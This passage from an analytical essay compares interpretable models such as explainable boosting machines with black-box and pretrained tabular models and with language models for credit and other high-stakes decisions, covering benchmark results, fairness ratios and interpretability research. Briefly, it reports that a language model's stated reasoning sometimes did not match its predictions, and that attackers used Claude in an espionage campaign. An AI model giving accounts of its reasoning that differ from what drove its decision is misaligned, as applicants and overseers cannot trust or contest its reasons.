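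The EBM did badly on one dataset, about bicycles, where its typical error was 0.060, nearly 50% higher than XGBoost's 0.041. Zschech and colleagues still conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and their results support that for most of the datasets. But they ran the models on default or recommended settings, which probably favours EBMs, since boosted trees tend to gain more from tuning.

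Rudin's team built an interpretable model for a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, using data from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. The model sorts 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, calculates a small risk score for each group, and combines the scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, report an AUC of 0.806 for this model and 0.800 for the best black boxes, XGBoost and a small neural network. The difference from XGBoost was not statistically significant.

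The reason for the tie is interesting. Before training, the team cut each input into ranges, choosing the cut-offs that best separated good borrowers from bad ones. They gave the same ranges to the competing models:

| Model | AUC with original inputs | AUC with inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
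| Rudin's team's model | – | 0.806 |

Better data preparation improved each of the three competing models by more than the final differences in the table, and it removed XGBoost's advantage over plain logistic regression. This fits Rudin's experience that work on the data matters more than the choice of algorithm. However, the result comes from one fairly small dataset on which nearly all the well-prepared models performed alike. It can't show that interpretable models would remain competitive on datasets where black boxes do have an advantage.

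### The newest models for tables

Black boxes do perform better on broader benchmarks. *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark with 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. Each dataset counts as a match between two methods, and a method with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. In *TabArena* (2025), the best version of the EBM was rated 1,292 and the best version of LightGBM 1,532. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four out of five datasets.

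Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win, but the benchmark also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. For a loan model with an AUC of 0.80, a 14.4% cut in the distance to a perfect score would raise the AUC to about 0.83, a gain few lenders would call negligible. The best EBM entry combined several tuned models, which would be harder to read than one. A tuned EBM that wasn't combined with others had a rating of only 1,236.

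Since then, pretrained models have overtaken boosted trees. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network that its developers train once on a very large number of artificial tables. A lender can then give it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with some new applicants, and it predicts the new applicants' outcomes without further training. It is a complete black box, because nobody can trace how it combines the old cases into a prediction.

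In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) list *TabArena* ratings from October 2026. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957 points, TabPFN-3.5 had 1,859 and the best LightGBM entry had 1,410. Ratings depend on which methods take part, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2025. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives that model nearly the same rating, 1,866, with a margin of 65 points below and 87 above. Since EBMs were well behind LightGBM in 2025, and LightGBM is now well behind the pretrained models, the accuracy gap between EBMs and the best black-box models has probably grown.

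The gap is smaller on credit data. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, including the Taiwan credit card data. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and CatBoost was the best conventional method, at 0.750. The difference of 0.014 happens to equal what Gill and colleagues' boosting machine lost to its constraints. The difference was also consistent, with TabPFN-3 coming first in 25 of the 70 test rounds and CatBoost in 4. The pretrained models gained most when there were few cases or few defaults. Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM or any other GAM, so a lender who wants to know how much AUC an EBM would lose against TabPFN-3 has to compare them on its own loans.

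One solution might be to make the pretrained models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of such models with a weighted average of past outcomes and kept accuracy on a par with existing models across 55 datasets. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction. But the network still computes the similarity between borrowers in layers that nobody can interpret. An applicant told that she resembles forty people who defaulted would still not know whether her income or her debts led to the refusal.

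### Does a small gap mean anything?

Hall argues that people read too much into leaderboards. In *Exploring the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) with Patrick Hall*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, he complained about data scientists who choose a black box because its AUC is better "in the fourth or fifth decimal". He argued that anyone who ranks models by tiny differences without margins of error is "just playing with numbers". He also thinks users care about how a system behaves in the world, including what it costs and whether it breaks the law, and that a fixed test set measures little of this.

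At the time, Hall was rerunning TabReD, a benchmark of eight tabular datasets from the technology company Yandex, with explainable models added. He suspected that these models would perform slightly worse than the best black-box models, and he promised to share the results.

His point about margins of error is right for some of the comparisons above and wrong for others. The 2020 mortgage study gives no margins, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. They imply that about one test loan in ten was high-priced. With that share and 39,662 test loans, a standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.012 for the difference between the two boosting machines, even if their errors were unrelated. The actual difference of 0.014 is slightly larger, so it is probably real. The neural networks differed by 0.003, against a margin of about ±0.010, so their order could easily have been reversed.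 This calculation covers only the luck of which loans were in the test set. A second training run might change the results further, especially for the XNN, which is sensitive to its random starting weights.

Koklev calculated margins of error by resampling each test set 1,000 times and scoring both models on the same samples. The AUC loss was distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 15 combinations of dataset and library. For XGBoost, the loss on the Lending Club loans was between 0.1% and 0.2%, which is clearly real but of little practical importance. On the German credit data, it ranged from a 1.0% gain to a 3.2% loss, because the test set had only 300 cases. The small average loss on that data is therefore weak evidence that constraints lower AUC only slightly on small datasets. Koklev also split each dataset into training and test cases only once, so the margins are probably too narrow.

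The EBM trailed LightGBM by 240 points in *TabArena*, with margins of error under 30 points either way, so the deficit is much too large for Hall's objection to apply. His prediction that explainable models would perform just below the best black boxes looks too optimistic for EBMs on general tabular data, although it fits the credit results fairly well.

Random test sets cannot show whether black boxes lose their advantage on new data, because the test cases come from the same period and population as the training data. *BeyondArena*, a newer benchmark whose results Cheng and colleagues also list, includes datasets whose test cases come from a later period or from different groups. TabPFN-3.5's lead over the best LightGBM entry implies a win rate of about 93% on *TabArena* and 77% to 79% on *BeyondArena*. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the change in testing may not be the only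 reason for the drop. Hall is right that leads can shrink under more realistic conditions, but a model that wins more than three times out of four still has a real advantage.

Koklev's Lending Club test was closer to real use because the models learned from loans issued up to 2015 and predicted the outcomes of loans issued in 2017 and 2018. The constrained and unconstrained models performed almost equally well. This is encouraging for lenders with large portfolios, but with so much data, the constraints might have reduced performance only slightly on a random test set too.

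### Fairness

If constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly, the case for them depends on what a lender gains. Most directly, a constraint guarantees that changing an input won't move the prediction in the wrong direction. Koklev found that an unconstrained model of the Taiwan data sometimes lowered a customer's predicted risk when payments were further behind. The constraint removed those dips and reduced AUC by 0.8% with XGBoost.

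Gill and colleagues also tested their constrained mortgage models for disparate impact between groups, counting a prediction as favourable if it put the chance of a high-priced loan at 20% or less. They report the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's. A ratio below 0.8 usually prompts a review. The percentages of favourable outcomes below are calculated from the ratios and differences in the study.

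| | Monotonic boosting machine | XNN |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers with a favourable prediction | 82% | 83% |
| Black borrowers with a favourable prediction | 63% | 62% |
| Black-White adverse impact ratio | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| Black borrowers wrongly predicted to have a high-priced loan | 31.5% | 29.5% |
| White borrowers wrongly predicted to have a high-priced loan | 15.0% | 12.0% |

Both models' ratios fell below 0.8. The ratios between women and men were about 0.95. The last two rows give the share of borrowers with ordinary loans whom each model wrongly flagged. The more accurate XNN wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups, but it improved more for White borrowers, so the ratio between the groups got worse. A lender would have to decide whether Black borrowers are better off with fewer errors or with a smaller gap.

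Gill and colleagues did not test the unconstrained models for discrimination, so their study cannot show how constraints affect it. There is no strong reason to expect a reduction. A monotonicity constraint requires the model to treat a higher loan-to-value ratio as riskier for everyone, and if Black borrowers have higher ratios on average, the constraint keeps that disadvantage in place. A lender can measure disparities without an interpretable model, since the tests use only predictions and outcomes. An interpretable model could help find the input that causes a disparity, but only if the people who read it notice the problem.

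### Whether people catch more errors

Experiments on people give mixed support to the idea that they will. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked participants to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a model. Across several experiments with 3,800 people in total, the model used either two or eight inputs, and only some participants could see how it calculated its prediction.

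Participants who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that participants were overloaded with information and, busy with the model's arithmetic, paid less attention to whether the apartment was unusual.

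These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a trained credit analyst might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools Hall recommends, the additive models in InterpretML and Shapley values. They observed 11 at work and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

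Neither study tested the kind of review Hall has in mind, in which people examine a model at length before anyone uses it. An expert can find a suspicious pattern this way, as Hall did when he noticed in the credit-card data that customers with negative bills defaulted more often. A bank could test whether its own reviewers can do the same by planting a few such errors in a model and counting how many they find, once with an EBM's curves and once with a black box and its Shapley values.

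## How far the argument reaches for large language models

The models Hall recommends turn one row of a table into one number. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Anyone can paste a loan application into one and ask whether to approve it. In *Risk Management for LLMs*, a talk from about the end of 2023, Hall argued against making decisions by "guessing the next word" when other kinds of AI exist for that purpose. In his 2024 interview with The AI Fundamentalists, he complained that people were using content generators for high-stakes decisions where "they should have been using an explainable classifier". He expected to spend five or ten years teaching students not to do this, and thought generative AI was "not really going to work".

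He has since become much more positive about the technology. GW School of Business (2025) made him its first chief AI officer in November. Hall (2026) reported in January, in *Chief AI Officer Report*, that 61 students had built AI agents for a competition and that a fraud-detection agent was among the winners. He said that AI now "actually seems to work pretty well" in *A Conversation with Professor Patrick Hall on Leading AI Strategy in Academia*, an episode of the podcast Market News with Rodney Lake recorded after his appointment. He was especially impressed by coding agents, which write and run programs. Almost every student group that used one did better than the best group of the semester before.

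His advice about decisions has changed much less. "Don't let AI think for you," he told the podcast's listeners. When he wants a chatbot's input on a decision, he asks it for options, or decides first and asks for feedback. He was talking about everyday work rather than credit or parole, but he did not withdraw his earlier objection.

In that objection, Hall claims that a small model does the job better and that generative systems cannot reason. Recent evidence mostly supports him about small models and contradicts him about reasoning.

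### Language models on loan records

In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the Taiwan credit-card records. They described each customer in text, showed the model 12 past customers with their outcomes, and asked it for a verdict and a probability of default. They compared Claude with models trained on 24,000 customers, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on different random samples of the data.

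| Model | AUC | Share of defaulters caught | Share of flagged customers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.719 | 47% | 53% |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 25% | 71% |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 37% | 67% |
| Language model given the forest's prediction | 0.782 | 49% | 56% |

The language model ranked customers worse than the forest did. It also did no better than the single, readable decision tree in Hall's guidelines, which had an AUC of 0.74 on other customers from the same records.

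The language model caught more defaulters than the forest, but mainly because it flagged 20% of customers and the forest flagged 12%. A lender who wants to catch more defaulters can make the forest flag more customers. When Datta and Prahallad trained a forest with extra copies of the defaulters' records, it caught 56% of defaulters in a larger test set, more than any version of the language model did.

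In the last row of the table, which combines the two models, the language model's ranking of customers improved only because its input included the forest's prediction, and it was still slightly worse than the ranking from the forest alone. Adding the language model's predictions to the forest's input did not improve the forest's results.

The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage, since it was given data on 12 past customers instead of 24,000 and had its extended reasoning switched off. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) removed the first disadvantage by putting the whole training table into the prompt. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, without tools, on small datasets, and it still performed worse than simple conventional methods.

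Garnelo and Czarnecki then looked for the cause. The model could read the table well enough to find a column containing the answers among as many as 60 others and copy it. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at once made no difference. Even when the researchers completely separated two groups of cases, so that the conventional methods all succeeded, the language model got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

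The number of columns did affect the language model's performance. Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number by combining the columns of 31 datasets into new columns with random weights. As the number rose, eight conventional methods held steady or improved, but the language model got worse. The credit-card records have 23 columns, and with about 16 or more, the language model did no better on most datasets than always picking the most common answer.

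However, these mixed columns have no meaning, so the model could not use facts from its training, such as that late payers are riskier. Datta and Prahallad kept the meaning of the columns. When they cut the 23 inputs to the forest's eight most important, the AUC rose only from 0.719 to 0.723, so the number of columns may matter less in real loan files. Newer language models may also do better than Opus 4.6.

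Neither test covers the most sensible way to use a language model on tabular data, which is to have a coding agent write a program that trains a conventional model. The agent could train an explainable boosting machine as easily as a random forest. The trained model would make the decisions, so the lender would still face Hall's original question of which kind of model to use.

Older evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites two studies, one on deaths from COVID-19 and one on a range of clinical predictions, in which conventional models beat language models on structured records.

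The available evidence on hiring concerns consistency rather than accuracy. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 language models on pairs of cases that differed in one detail and counted how often the verdict changed. Changing someone's credentials reversed 10.9% of hiring verdicts. In finance, changing an analyst's credentials reversed 22.6% of investment recommendations, and rewording the case reversed 20.4%. Changing demographic details reversed only 2.2% of verdicts on average across all areas.

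Some of those reversals may be reasonable, because a job applicant's credentials can be relevant. But rewording a case should not change the recommendation, and when it does, the problem is close to the local bias that Hall warns about in credit models. A generalized additive model (GAM) can react to wording only if wording is one of its inputs.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike a random forest, a language model can write an explanation of its decision in plain English, which a lender might be tempted to copy into an adverse action notice. This explanation has the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation. The model produces it the same way it produces any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the calculation behind the decision.

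Garnelo and Czarnecki found such a mismatch in their model's reasoning, which sometimes included a statement that it would guess and sometimes gave a decision rule that its predictions did not follow. This evidence comes from one model on a task it did badly, so it does not show how often a language model's stated reasons are inaccurate when it decides well. But a lender would care most about the reasons behind bad decisions, since those are the decisions applicants need to contest.

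Making explanations easier to read will not solve this problem. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, criticize post-hoc methods for giving numbers instead of a coherent account, and they train language models to explain decisions such as credit approvals. An applicant would probably find such an account easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, but she would still need to know whether it was true.

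A lender can partly test whether a language model's stated reason is the real one by changing the facts. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and its explanation cites her high card balance. The lender can lower the balance in the file, keep everything else the same, and rerun the model several times. If the model keeps refusing her however low the balance goes, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A lender using an explainable boosting machine doesn't need this test, because the value on the balance curve is part of the calculation.

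Lawyers at the firm Debevoise argue in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that critics ask too much. They say people can already explain most generative AI decisions about as well as human ones, because human decision-making is also largely unknowable. This is a fair reply when the alternative is a human judgement, such as a manager's choice between two job candidates after interviews. It is weaker for consumer credit, where the alternative is often a scorecard whose reasons anyone can check by arithmetic.

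### "Memorizing and calculating"

Hall also made a stronger claim in the 2024 interview, that all current AI systems, including generative ones, are "memorizing and calculating technologies" and "not reasoning and judging technologies". His example was mapping apps that directed California drivers towards wildfires because the roads there were empty.

Language models memorize some of their training data. Garnelo and Czarnecki showed this by removing every example of one category from a dataset and asking their model to classify the missing cases. The right label could not be learned from the prompt, so the conventional methods all scored zero. But on two famous datasets, one on breast cancer and one on irises, the language model gave the original labels almost perfectly, so it must have remembered them from its training. Good results on well-known public data are therefore weak evidence of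 how well a model would classify a lender's own customers.

However, the claim is out of date as a description of everything these systems can do. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, including some posed by Paul Erdős, and a model cannot memorize a solution that nobody has found. One could still call the work calculation, since everything a computer does is calculation, but that would not rule out reasoning.

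Later events also count against Hall's view of hacking. In 2024 he told companies to worry about copyright rather than "impossible hacks". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, a few of which they broke into.

Hall's argument about context is stronger, because no system can take account of a fact it isn't given. But this applies at least as much to the models he recommends. An explainable boosting machine whose only inputs are an applicant's income, debts and loan size can't use any other information about her. A language model could also read her letter explaining that she missed two payments while she was in hospital.

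Hall's case for interpretable models does not depend on the claim that generative systems cannot reason. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it, but a refusal of credit comes with no proof, so the applicant can check it only if she can see how the lender reached it. A language model might reason well, but if the reasons it gave were unreliable, she still could not appeal the refusal.

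### Where the remedy stops working

The models Hall recommends depend on having a limited number of named inputs. A lender can require that predicted risk never fall as the loan-to-value ratio rises, because the ratio means the same thing in every file. The effect of a word depends on its context. "Late" counts against an applicant in "always late with payments" and in her favour in "never late with payments". Similarly, a bright pixel in an X-ray may be bone in one image and a tumour in another.

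Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, also fail on text because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. An explainable boosting machine can include terms for pairs of inputs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words at once. These models also return a single number, so they can't write a letter or a medical summary, which takes hundreds of connected choices.

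For such uses, Hall recommends managing the risks instead. In his 2023 talk he advised companies to study past failures in the AI Incident Database, limit the length of chat sessions, collect complaints from users and make sure someone can switch the system off quickly. He also works on ARIA, a NIST programme that tests chatbots with benchmarks, people who try to make them fail, and ordinary users. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Hall co-wrote, argues that benchmarks alone cannot show what happens when people act on a system's output. Schwartz and Waters, two of his co-authors, take the idea further in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), which describes a forum that will test commercial systems with large panels of users.

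In the 2023 talk, Hall suggests using his older methods to test the end result when a language model is only one step in a process that ends in a yes or no or a number. For example, an employer that uses a chatbot to summarise CVs can still calculate the adverse impact ratio of its final shortlist. This could reveal that the process disadvantages a group, but it would not explain why a particular candidate was rejected.

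### Making language models easier to read

Many high-stakes decisions fall between tabular problems and open-ended tasks because the evidence is text but the answer is yes or no. In these cases, a language model can extract the inputs from the text, and a GAM can use them to make the decision. For example, the language model might read the letter about the hospital stay and record two missed payments, a medical cause and 14 months of on-time payments since. A loan officer can compare those entries with the letter, and the applicant can see how much each one added to her score.

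The GAM in this arrangement is interpretable by design, but the extraction step remains a black box, and its mistakes add up over many entries, as typing errors do on COMPAS's long form. The choice of entries matters even more. If a lender asked the language model to rate each applicant's "reliability" from 1 to 10, the unexplained judgement would move into an input. The GAM's curve would show how that rating affected the score, but not how the language model chose it.

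A concept-bottleneck language model has a similar division within its network. It scores named concepts, such as "mentions stable employment", and then bases its answer on those scores. People can read the step from concepts to answer, so that part is interpretable by design. The layers that score the concepts are as hard to follow as those in any other network, and a score can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest.

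Weight-sparse transformers instead change the connections between a model's units. In an ordinary language model, each unit, or neuron, takes in signals from many others. Designers train a weight-sparse model with nearly all of those connections set to zero, so researchers can sometimes trace a simple behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, through a handful of units. This is also interpretability by design, although someone still has to find the path after training, and the path for a quotation mark is far simpler than one for a credit decision.

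Other researchers try to understand ordinary networks after training. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) use representation engineering to detect and reduce bias in language models' mortgage decisions. They look for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to a concept, then adjust those patterns. A lender could apply this kind of method to a model it already has, but the result would be a post-hoc account of only part of the model's behaviour.

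A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many matched recognisable concepts. One matched the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

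That experiment suggests that at least some features affect the model's answers. But the second network only approximates the first one's activity, so Rudin's objection to surrogates still applies to whatever it leaves out. Even a full list of features would not make the network interpretable in Hall's sense. Nobody can follow a prediction through the 101 trees of his monotonic credit model, and a language model combines far more than 101 neurons to produce each word.
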